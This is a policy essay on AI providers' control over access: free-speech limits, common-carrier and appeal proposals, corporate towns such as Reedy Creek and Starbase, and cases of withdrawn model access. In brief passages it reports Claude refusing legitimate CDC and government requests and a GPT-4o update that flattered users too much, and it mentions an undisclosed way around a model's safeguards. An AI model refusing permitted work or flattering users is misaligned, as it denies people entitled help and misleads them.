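Platforms also have free-speech rights of their own, which can limit what a state may require of them. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law banned platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A majority went on to say that Facebook and YouTube make protected editorial choices when they select and rank posts for their main feeds, and that Texas could not override those choices to create what it considered a better balance of opinion.

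The Court left room for other kinds of regulation. It suggested that passing on direct messages may involve less editorial choice than arranging a feed, and it said governments could use competition law to protect access to information. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argued after the decision that a state might still be able to stop a payment processor from refusing customers over their politics.

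An AI answer may have a stronger claim to protection than a feed, because the provider's own model writes it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are speech and that disturbing cases are no reason to abandon that principle. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* treats such arguments as the industry's usual way of resisting any regulation, including rules to protect children. Courts have not settled the question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

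Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related question in *Moody*. She was unsure whether a human being has made a choice that the First Amendment protects if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what "hateful" means.

Even if AI answers are protected speech, a law limiting when providers can close accounts could be constitutional, because it would affect who can buy access to a model without changing what the model writes. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2006, when it let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters. It reasoned that hosting job interviews was not speech, although the schools' teaching was. A law that made a model answer every lawful question would be harder to defend, because it would force the provider to produce text it objected to.

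### The duty to serve everyone

A common carrier, such as a railway or telephone company, must serve all paying customers on fair terms. Applying this duty to AI would not require showing that the provider resembles a government. But the duty usually applies to businesses that carry other people's goods or messages, and a chatbot does not fit that description well.

Ohio's failed attempt to have Google's search engine declared a common carrier shows the difficulty. The state's attorney general sued partly because he thought Google favoured its own products. A state trial judge dismissed the case in 2025, ruling that Google carries nothing for others and creates its own product when it compiles a page of results (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Google Search Isn't a "Common Carrier" (DUH)*). An appeal court agreed in June 2026, also finding that Google does not serve users "indifferently" (Koenig,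 2026, *Ohio Appeals Court Agrees*). The presiding judge did not think the courts were the place to address the attorney general's concerns (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Google Beats Ohio's Attempt to Strictly Regulate Search Function*).

A judge who sees a list of links as Google's own product would be even more likely to see an AI answer that way. American regulators may not be able to impose the duty on their own either. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the national net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, because Congress had not given the regulator the power to impose them.

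*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) therefore proposes a new federal law that borrows from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies. The proposed law would ban "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination between similar customers in price, speed, reliability and access to models. A provider could not favor its own applications, or those of companies it has invested in, over outside customers. It also could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use their confidential business information to compete with them.

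Ramzanali and Rajan cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on direct access to models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those shares alone put the concentration index at 2,770, well into the highly concentrated range. But OpenAI had about half the market at the end of 2023, so customers had been able to switch providers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a temporary leader can do lasting damage to the businesses that depend on it.

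The proposed law might also survive a First Amendment challenge because its purpose is fair competition. In *Moody*, the Court contrasted Texas's law with rules that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court had upheld those rules because the government wanted to keep local broadcasters in business, whereas Texas wanted to change the mix of opinions.

The blogger vrypan (2026) goes further in *llms should be common carriers*, arguing that customers should be free to use a model's output for any lawful purpose, including training a competing model. This could produce more alternatives, but vrypan concedes that it would probably raise prices in the short term. It would also make a model's abilities easier to copy without its safeguards.

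Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, questions whether common carriage is a coherent body of law and whether it can show which internet rules are wise or constitutional. Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by listing the practices they want to ban, as Ramzanali and Rajan do, instead of arguing over whether AI is like a telephone.

### Dangerous uses

Providers also need to refuse some customers for safety reasons. An AI provider's model might write the instructions for two criminals' weapon, while a telephone company only carries their conversation. The provider may have to cut someone off within minutes, before it can be sure what they intend.

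Ramzanali and Rajan intend their law to allow this. It would not require providers to serve organisations under US sanctions or controlled by foreign adversaries, and they want a further exception for fraud, illegal activity and security threats. The draft of that last exception should say that providers may refuse service to prevent misuse. Read literally, it says only that they have no duty to protect against it. A provider could still argue that a refusal was reasonable, but it should not have to rely on a court agreeing.

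### Notice, reasons and appeal

A narrower law could leave providers free to choose their customers but require a fair procedure when they close an account. Providers would have to warn the customer when that was safe, explain which rule the customer had broken, and have a person review any appeal. This would give customers some of what Elizabeth Anderson means by the rule of law, although they would still have no say in the rules.

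The draft by Ramzanali and Rajan does little of this. It would require providers to publish their policies on refusing service, but not to explain individual decisions or hear appeals. In the United States, customers' rights therefore depend mainly on their contracts. OpenAI's 2025 terms let individual users appeal to its support team, so the company judges its own decision.

In Europe, the Digital Services Act already requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they close an account for breaking their rules. Larger online platforms must also offer an appeal that software alone cannot decide, and users can take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision is not binding. These appeal rights cover services that spread users' posts to the public, so they probably do not protect someone who talks privately to a chatbot.

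The other legal model is a 2019 EU regulation for businesses that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. The platform must normally give a business 30 days' notice and reasons before ending its service. A company that buys access to an AI model is unlikely to qualify, because the provider does not connect it with shoppers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a plan to simplify digital law.

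The Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome, while another said the platforms could expand their existing appeal systems. The Supreme Court left open in *Moody* how far such rules can go. Closing an account is much rarer than removing a post and usually does more harm, so a duty to explain closures should be easier to justify.

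An appeal may not change the result. YouTube told Prager University about the restrictions on its videos and let it appeal to human reviewers, but at least some of the videos stayed restricted. Detailed reasons for a closure can also help people evade safeguards. A provider could reduce this risk by naming the rule a customer broke but not the words that triggered the closure.

### One closed account under two rules

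Suppose a small firm uses one provider's model to run software that pest-control companies use to check which chemicals are dangerous to mix. An automated system flags the questions about poisonous gases and closes the firm's account. The firm loses $2,000 in sales each day it is offline, and rebuilding the product around another model would take two weeks and $50,000.

If the closure is a mistake and the firm has no way to appeal, it loses $28,000 in sales and pays $50,000 for the rebuild, or $78,000 in total. If a person must review the decision within three days and restores the account, the firm loses $6,000. A broad duty to serve would also entitle the firm to its account, but a court or regulator could take months to enforce that duty. By then, the firm would already have paid for the rebuild.

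Now suppose the provider closes the account because a competitor is about to buy the firm, much as Anthropic restricted access for the coding company Windsurf in 2025. With 30 days' notice, the firm could rebuild its product before losing access and avoid the lost sales. It would still have to pay the $50,000, because a fair procedure does not stop a provider from ending service for a reason the customer dislikes, though a duty of equal treatment could.

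In a third version, one of the firm's customers really is trying to make a poisonous gas. Both rules should let the provider act at once:

| Why the account closed | Notice, reasons and appeal | Duty to serve everyone equally |
|---|---|---|
| The automated system made a mistake | The firm is back online in days | The firm wins, perhaps after months |
| A competitor is buying the firm | The firm has 30 days to move | The provider must keep serving it |
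| A user is seeking a weapon | The provider blocks access at once, and the appeal fails | The provider may refuse, but may have to defend its decision in court |

The broad duty is riskiest in the third case. If a judge could order the provider to restore access while the lawsuit continued, a mistaken order could lead to deaths. The threat of lawsuits could also make providers slower to close suspicious accounts. Under the narrow rule, the account would stay closed during the review, so safety would depend less on how quickly the provider could prove its suspicions.

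The narrow rule also looks affordable for business accounts. If a provider closed 1,000 accounts like this one in a month, reviewing every closure at $200 each would cost $200,000. If 50 closures were mistakes and the reviewers corrected them all, those 50 firms would save $72,000 each, or $3.6 million in total. For someone who pays $20 a month, a $200 review would cost ten months' fees, so providers could use a cheaper check for those accounts, as long as people could still download their conversations.

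The argument for requiring notice, reasons and appeal is therefore stronger than the argument for a general duty to serve everyone. Lawmakers could also ban refusing customers for competitive reasons, which would cover the second case without limiting refusals on safety grounds. Because a provider could falsely cite misuse to get rid of a competitor, lawmakers would need a way to test such claims. A regulator could compare how the provider had treated other customers who asked similar questions.

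## Disney's district and Starbase: companies as local governments

Chickasaw's owner was a company rather than a government, so Grace Marsh had to persuade the Supreme Court that constitutional limits still applied there. Disney and SpaceX, by contrast, have obtained legal local governments of their own, with powers a landlord lacks, such as zoning and public borrowing. SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of Grok, since February 2026, so the company behind Starbase, America's best-known new company town, is also an AI provider. Other AI providers have no towns, but they bargain with local governments over data centres and help write the laws they must follow.

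### Why some firms now want a city government

George Pullman avoided a city government because it would have had voters. Highsmith (2026), in *The New Corporate Enclaves*, argues that some firms have since got around this problem by using municipalities where almost nobody lives, or where the only residents are the company's own people. Such a municipality poses little risk to the company and can shield its property from neighbouring governments' taxes and regulations. Controlling workers at home is no longer the main purpose, since most of them live elsewhere.

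In 1991, Vernon, an industrial city surrounded by Los Angeles, had 51,000 people during the day and 152 at night. Until recently, everyone who lived there worked for the city or was related to someone who did. People in the surrounding neighbourhoods breathed the pollution from Vernon's factories but could not vote in its elections.

Highsmith and two co-authors searched 138 million property tax records for places with far more taxable property than their neighbours, using this ratio:

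fiscal capacity ratio = property wealth per resident of the municipality ÷ property wealth per resident of the metropolitan area

They found 502 municipalities with a ratio of at least 3. Many are rich suburbs, such as Malibu. But in five of the top ten, including Vernon and two tiny cities inside Disney World, more than 80 percent of the tax base was not housing. A high ratio does not prove that a firm controls the council. Champ, Missouri, has 10 residents and a $20 million waste site, or $2 million of property per person, but showing that the site's owner controls the council would require finding out who those residents are.

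### Disney's Reedy Creek district

In the 1960s Disney secretly bought about 25,000 acres of swamp near Orlando, Florida. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the company made states compete for the park and told officials that it wanted its own government in return. *DeSantis vs. Disney*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the company's request as a modest one, to build roads and leave it alone. In 1967 the legislature created the Reedy Creek Improvement District, which covered Disney's land.

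The district could write its own building code, control land use, run public services, tax property to pay for them, and even build a nuclear power station. The state kept the right to inspect its lifts. The district could issue tax-exempt bonds, which carry lower rates because investors pay no federal income tax on the interest. On $100 million of debt, paying 4 percent instead of 5 saves $1 million a year. Universal Studios, a few miles away, had to borrow privately and ask local officials for permission to build. Disney still paid county and state taxes, so the district protected it more from regulation than from taxation.

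Only people who owned land in the district could sit on its five-member board. Disney gave each approved candidate the deed to a five-acre plot, and the candidate returned the land when they left the board. Landowners elected the board with one vote per acre. The five members therefore had 25 votes between them, in a district of about 25,000 acres that Disney dominated.

Walt Disney had planned a city of 20,000 people on the site, but the company dropped the idea after his death. Before building the town of Celebration in the 1990s, the company took the land out of the district, because the residents would have been voters. On a typical day the district had 77,000 workers and 160,000 visitors, and almost none of them could vote there.

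Highsmith contrasts these workers with those at Disneyland in Anaheim, California, where residents voted in 2018 for a minimum wage of $18 an hour at large resorts by 2022. Disney World's workers could not propose such a measure in a district that Disney ran. But Florida has generally barred cities from setting their own minimum wages since 2003, so a normal city government at Disney World could not have passed Anaheim's law either. Florida's workers could vote on the issue at state level, and in 2020 the state's voters approved a minimum wage that rose to $15 in 2026.

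### Florida's takeover

In March 2022 Disney criticised a new Florida law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Less than a month later Governor Ron DeSantis signed a two-page law that would dissolve the district in June 2023. The law included no plan for the district's debt of about $1 billion. Orange County's tax collector estimated that the county would have to raise property taxes by 15 to 20 percent to cover $163 million in services and debt payments.

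In early 2023 the legislature changed course. It kept the district and most of its powers, renamed it the Central Florida Tourism Oversight District and let the governor appoint the board. Before the new members took over, the old board signed most of its authority over to Disney. The agreement was to last until 21 years after the death of the last of King Charles III's descendants who were alive when it was signed.

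Disney also sued, alleging that the state had punished it for its political speech. A federal judge dismissed that case in January 2024, and in March Disney accepted that the agreement with the old board was void. Disney no longer controlled the district, but in June the new board approved a 15-year plan under which the company could invest up to $17 billion in the resort.

The new board had reasonable grounds for wanting the old system gone. The arrangement with the five-acre plots is hard to defend, and the board commissioned a law professor's report on the district's legitimacy, *A Legal and Structural Analysis of the Legitimacy and Consequences* (Kochan, 2023). But the takeover did little for local accountability. The governor now chooses the board instead of Disney, and few Florida voters would remove a governor over zoning at a theme park. Disney's workers and people in the two neighbouring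 counties gained no vote on the board.

Officials did not turn against company districts in general. In 2023 Orange County's board unanimously approved a new district for a Universal theme park, with Universal and Hilton as the only landowners. Suglia's *Company Districts* describes the Disney takeover as a likely political reaction and recommends that states deal with each such district individually. A law written for one company can fit the facts better, but it is also the easiest kind to use as punishment. A general rule could, for example, require every district above a certain size to have board members elected by the surrounding county. That would have given Orlando's residents a say and been much harder to use against a critic.

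### Starbase

Residents around SpaceX's launch site in South Texas voted 212 to 6 to form the city of Starbase. The vote took place on 3 May 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Starbase (Unincorporated Village), Texas, Establish City of Starbase Initiative (May 2025)*). Most of the voters were SpaceX employees, according to Fortune. The company had practical reasons for wanting a city. It already ran roads, utilities and medical care there (Space Insider, *SpaceX's Starbase is Officially a City in Texas*), and the county had rejected plans for more employee housing (Burke, 2025, *Texas town home to SpaceX renamed 'Starbase'*).

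Starbase's first mayor and both commissioners were current or former SpaceX employees. They approved the company's request for access-code gates on streets into the community. In October 2025 the city said it would hire SpaceX to provide fire and other emergency services. The city has since set up a volunteer fire department and begun planning a police force and a court, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Dusty Texas Town Needs Some Law and Order*.

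In their first week in office, the commissioners also asked SpaceX for a loan of $1.55 million, about 80 percent of the city's planned budget. The Texas Tribune's *Starbase, Texas' newest city, has liftoff* (2025) reports that the loan carried no interest. The city would need a property tax of at least 18.13 cents per $100 of value to repay it. That rate implies about $855 million of taxable property, or $1.7 million for each of roughly 500 residents.

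SpaceX also pays the property tax that helped repay its loan to the city. If it owned 90 percent of the taxable property, it would have supplied about $1.4 million of the repayment. A former manager of several Texas cities compared this to a shell game but said it was legal. The loan was interest-free, which is a good deal for residents. It also needed no approval from anyone outside the company and the city, because a private loan of less than a year avoids both the bond market and review by the state attorney general.

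Starbase has duties that Pullman never had. It must hold elections every two years, meet in public at least once a month and open its records to inspection, according to The Texas Tribune's *Starbase, the SpaceX site, is likely Texas’ next city* (2025). The First Amendment also binds it directly, as it does any other city. With about 250 registered voters, 126 could elect a different mayor. But most of them work for SpaceX and would be voting against their employer if they voted for lower launch noise or more public access.

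### The beach and the highway

One road, State Highway 4, leads to Starbase and the public beach at Boca Chica. A 2013 state law allows officials to close the beach during launches. Cameron County used to decide when, and SpaceX backed a bill to take that decision away from the county, according to Marfa Public Radio's *Elon Musk wanted to turn his SpaceX launch site into a city* (2025). Highsmith writes that the legislature gave the new city the power to close the beach and the highway, but the city shares that power with a state agency. The Texas Tribune's *Starbase will take partial control of beach* (2025) reports that the city closes the beach under a written order from the Texas Space Commission.

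Either way, the county lost its say just as the question became more important, because federal regulators have let SpaceX increase its launches from about 5 a year to 25. Unlike county officials, Starbase's commissioners don't answer to the people in Brownsville and other towns who use the beach. Most of the people they answer to work on the rockets.

Environmental groups and a tribe had challenged the closures in court under a 2009 amendment to the Texas constitution, approved by 77 percent of voters, that guarantees public access to beaches. In June 2026 the state supreme court unanimously ruled against them because the amendment gives private parties no right to sue (Langford and Lindell, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures*). The judges did not decide whether the closures were constitutional, and they left the tribe free to bring a separate claim about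 its religious practice. Public officials are now responsible for enforcing the amendment, but the attorney general's office had joined the case to defend the 2013 law.

### Why cities can seldom annex a company town now

Chicago annexed Pullman partly because the company's town voted only as part of Hyde Park. Most states now defer to the community that a city wants to annex. Los Angeles has repeatedly tried and failed to annex Vernon.

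Texas cities kept the power to annex land without consent for longer than most. In 2017 the legislature removed it in the 11 largest of the state's 254 counties, and a 2019 law extended the change to the rest. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019) presents the 2019 law as protection for property owners. The law fairly protects a farmer who may not want to pay city taxes, but it also protects a company that wants to stay outside a city.

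Under the 2019 law, a city can generally annex land only with a request from every owner, a petition from an area with fewer than 200 people, or a majority vote in a larger area (Zech, 2022). Starbase used the petition, which does not require every owner to agree. On 21 September 2026 it annexed 7,133 acres and grew to about eight times its former size.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the annexation was. City of Starbase's *c-4 Annexation* describes a procedure in which owners must request or agree to annexation. Mosbrucker-Garza (2026), in *SpaceX’s futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation*, reports 280 owners and at least 12 signatures, and calls the annexation neither requested nor voluntary. Twelve is a minimum, so it doesn't show how many owners agreed, but some clearly did not. Barbara Buckner, whose grandmother bought land there, asked how officials who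 worked for SpaceX could put residents first. A county commissioner, Sofia Benavides, thought the county had no way to stop the expansion, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (2026). Because hardly anyone lived on the land, a law meant to stop large cities from absorbing their neighbours did not stop a very small city from doing so.

Brownsville, the nearest large city, has meanwhile given up some of its territory. In August 2026 SpaceX offered up to $220 million for water projects if the city removed about 445 acres near its port from the city limits. In return for at most almost $500,000 an acre, SpaceX got freedom from the city's zoning but not the land itself. The company proposed the deal about ten days before the vote and said it would withdraw the offer unless commissioners accepted it that day. They agreed unanimously. *SpaceX to fund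 up to $220M in Brownsville water projects* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the mayor admitted the deal was rushed but said it would secure the city's water for generations. He may be right, since the projects should add about 18 million gallons a day to a city that uses 21 million.

### The case for private government

Reason calls Disney's Reedy Creek district America's greatest success in private governance. Disney turned a swamp into a resort with its own roads, drainage and fire service, and covered nearly all the cost. Greater Orlando grew from about 344,000 people to 1.5 million. As the single owner, Disney could plan the whole site without waiting for a council to agree. Reason argues that the district differs little from a shopping mall except in size, and its main criticism is that Florida should have offered Disney's competitors the same terms sooner.

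This is a good argument about how well the district provided services. It works best where everyone affected is either an owner or a visitor who can go elsewhere. Clarke and Hansmann (2025) similarly argue that special-purpose governments can resemble private firms when they provide one service to members with the same interests. They think the law has failed to keep up with such bodies, and they do not intend the comparison as praise. A drainage district fits their description well, but a district that also controls building safety and land use affects workers, neighbours and competitors whose interests differ from the landowner's.

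Reason concedes that Disney opposed regional transit plans and that the area has many low-paid jobs and expensive housing, but regards these as problems that come with prosperity. Orlando might well be poorer without Disney, but that doesn't show Disney needed to choose its own regulators. Disneyland has operated in Anaheim under an ordinary city council since 1955.

### Bargaining over data centres

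Most AI companies have no reason to form a city, because they can often get favourable terms from an existing one. Highsmith cites an estimate that state and local governments in the United States spend nearly $50 billion a year competing for business investment. A review of 543 subsidies found that large, profitable firms were the most likely to get them.

Economists reasonably argue that such bidding sends a project to the town where it does the most good. Suppose a data centre would be worth $30 million to one town and $20 million to another. The first town can win by offering just over $20 million, and it still gains nearly $10 million. But suppose the company keeps its plans secret, and officials in the second town wrongly believe the project is worth $35 million. The second town then wins by offering just over $30 million, and it loses more than $10 million.

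Secrecy is common in these deals. In Virginia, the legislature let a utility charge all its customers for a $65 million power connection that served Amazon. Amazon then applied for a discounted electricity rate and insisted on keeping the details secret. WTAW's *Grimes County Commissioners Approve Three SpaceX Agreements* (2026) reports that commissioners in Grimes County, Texas, voted four to one in June 2026 for tax breaks and other support for a SpaceX chip factory, and that none of the documents were on the county's website. Without them, residents could not have judged whether the deal was worth the price.

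A company with many possible sites has the stronger position in dealing with local governments, much as an employer does when workers have nowhere else to go. Local governments still have some leverage over data centres, which need large amounts of power and often water. Google's data centres account for 29 percent of water use in one Oregon city. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data centre that would have used city water. The refusal kept that water for residents but lost them the tax revenue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with a design that needed much less water.

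### Who writes the rules for AI

AI companies have also tried to change which level of government regulates them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal relief from state AI laws. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Dario Amodei, the head of another AI company, Anthropic, had publicly opposed the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

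Supporters of overriding state laws point out that developers might otherwise have to follow 50 sets of rules, which would be hardest for small ones. That is a good reason for Congress to pass a single national standard, but not for cancelling state laws before it does. Cancelling them first would leave residents without a regulator, much as the Texas law left the county without a say over its beach.

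In 2026 Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let outside evaluators test models without a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Companies often draft bills, and Congress is free to ignore them, but critics could not object to this one until someone leaked it.

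Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed tougher rules in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

The White House has so far relied on promises that companies made in a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six firms, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting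 it, and the company can also leave the accord.

### Would safety rules entrench the largest firms?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Allyn reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that critics of a slowdown also warn it could consolidate the leading developers' power just as many others are trying to catch up.

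The critics have some historical support, since the scrip law that coal lobbyists wrote for West Virginia mainly hurt independent shops. The cost of following safety rules can also fall hardest on small companies. If testing and audits cost every developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.02 percent of its annualized revenue, which is above $65 billion, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

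Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting smaller firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $10 million would be at most 2 percent of their revenue. But a small developer could also build a dangerous model. A government could test small developers' models at public expense, which would protect the public without driving the developers out of business.

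The effect of a slowdown on competition depends on who has to slow down. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average. If only the closed leaders stopped for 90 days and the others kept their pace, the gap would shrink to about one month. If everyone stopped, it would stay at four months. The followers might gain less if they learn from the leaders' newest models, or if the leaders could keep selling those models during the pause. Even so, a rule that binds only the strongest developers is poorly suited to protecting them from competition.

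Amodei's waiting period might prevent one kind of entrenchment. A developer that uses its best unreleased model to build a better one could pull further ahead with each round, and competitors could not buy the same help. A wait between rounds would limit that advantage. A wait agreed among the companies would be more worrying than one required by law, because competition law generally forbids rivals to limit output together, and customers would have no say in the terms.

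The critics' concern is most serious for rules on open-weight models. If a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could legally publish the weights of a model it covered. Customers of closed providers would lose the alternative that limits what those providers can charge. Lawmakers may still decide that some models are too dangerous to publish, but they should base that decision on tests of what each model can do. Companies that sell closed models should not set the threshold, since they would gain customers whenever an open model failed to meet it.

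## When AI providers changed or withdrew service

Providers of closed models already decide who can use them, and since 2025 customers have lost access to several models with little or no warning. Providers cut off access in some cases for business reasons and in others to prevent misuse, and the US government ordered or requested several more cutoffs. Most customers regained access within weeks, but seldom because they had a right to it.

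### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Software suppliers usually give notice before retiring a product, but the developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users none, and that their old conversations opened in GPT-5. Businesses that had built GPT-4o into their own software could keep using it. One ChatGPT user wrote in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* (2025) that customer support had promised in June to keep all existing models.

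Some users had come to depend on GPT-4o for emotional support. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that others cancelled their subscriptions. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for people on the $20 Plus plan. By 12 August all paying users had it by default, according to VentureBeat, but people on the free plan did not get it back.

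Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, about six months after the protest led it to restore the model for paying users. It gave two weeks' notice and said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Those six months may not have been good for all of them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025) reports that Altman was uneasy about some people's attachment to the model. OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that April because it flattered users too much.

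### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf made a coding tool that let programmers choose among models from several providers. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of three Claude models. Windsurf complained in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, that it had received less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay. It looked for capacity from other hosts and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users on the free plan could still choose Claude if they bought access from Anthropic themselves.

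Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude 3.x models when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). The shortage can't fully explain the cut, because programmers who brought their own Anthropic accounts to Windsurf still used Anthropic's computing power.

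Windsurf's paying users got a newer Claude model on 16 July, about six weeks later. By then OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf had collapsed, and Cognition, another coding company, had agreed to buy it instead. The change of buyer probably did more to restore access than Windsurf's public complaint.

### Claude and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

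The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology 73 minutes before the deadline. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to have no commercial dealings with it.

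Trump had given agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude, but several agencies cut off their staff's access at once. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the order, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

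In this case the customer, the Department of War, ended the service. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. Anthropic could not have switched Claude off, because it had no access to the copies running on the department's systems. It could only have stopped supplying new ones.

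Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate ban by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

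Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knows, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Both statements can be true, since Claude has other restrictions. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

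The America First Policy Institute makes the best argument for the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over how its product is lawfully used. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it does not justify telling contractors to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to defence.

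### Orders that reached other countries

In February 2025, after the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access but denied ever suspending its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process. It remains unclear who disconnected him and with how much warning.

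Khan could still write to anyone after changing services, because email works across providers. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

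The government's letter did not explain the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government seemed worried about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the cutoff. According to GovConWire, Anthropic made four security commitments to the government, including access to new models before release.

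The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI first offered the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. The company complied but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", DW reports. When the limits ended in July, a White House official insisted that companies needed no permission to release a model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Other developers had reason to doubt this, since the Commerce Department had forced two models off the market less than a month earlier.

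It is unclear how much the order improved security. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) mentions two evaluations in which Chinese models matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI still found open-weight models months behind. If Chinese models were as good, the order mainly took access away from people who obeyed it.

### Models for chosen users

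Anthropic had also limited access to a model on its own initiative. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos, although the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

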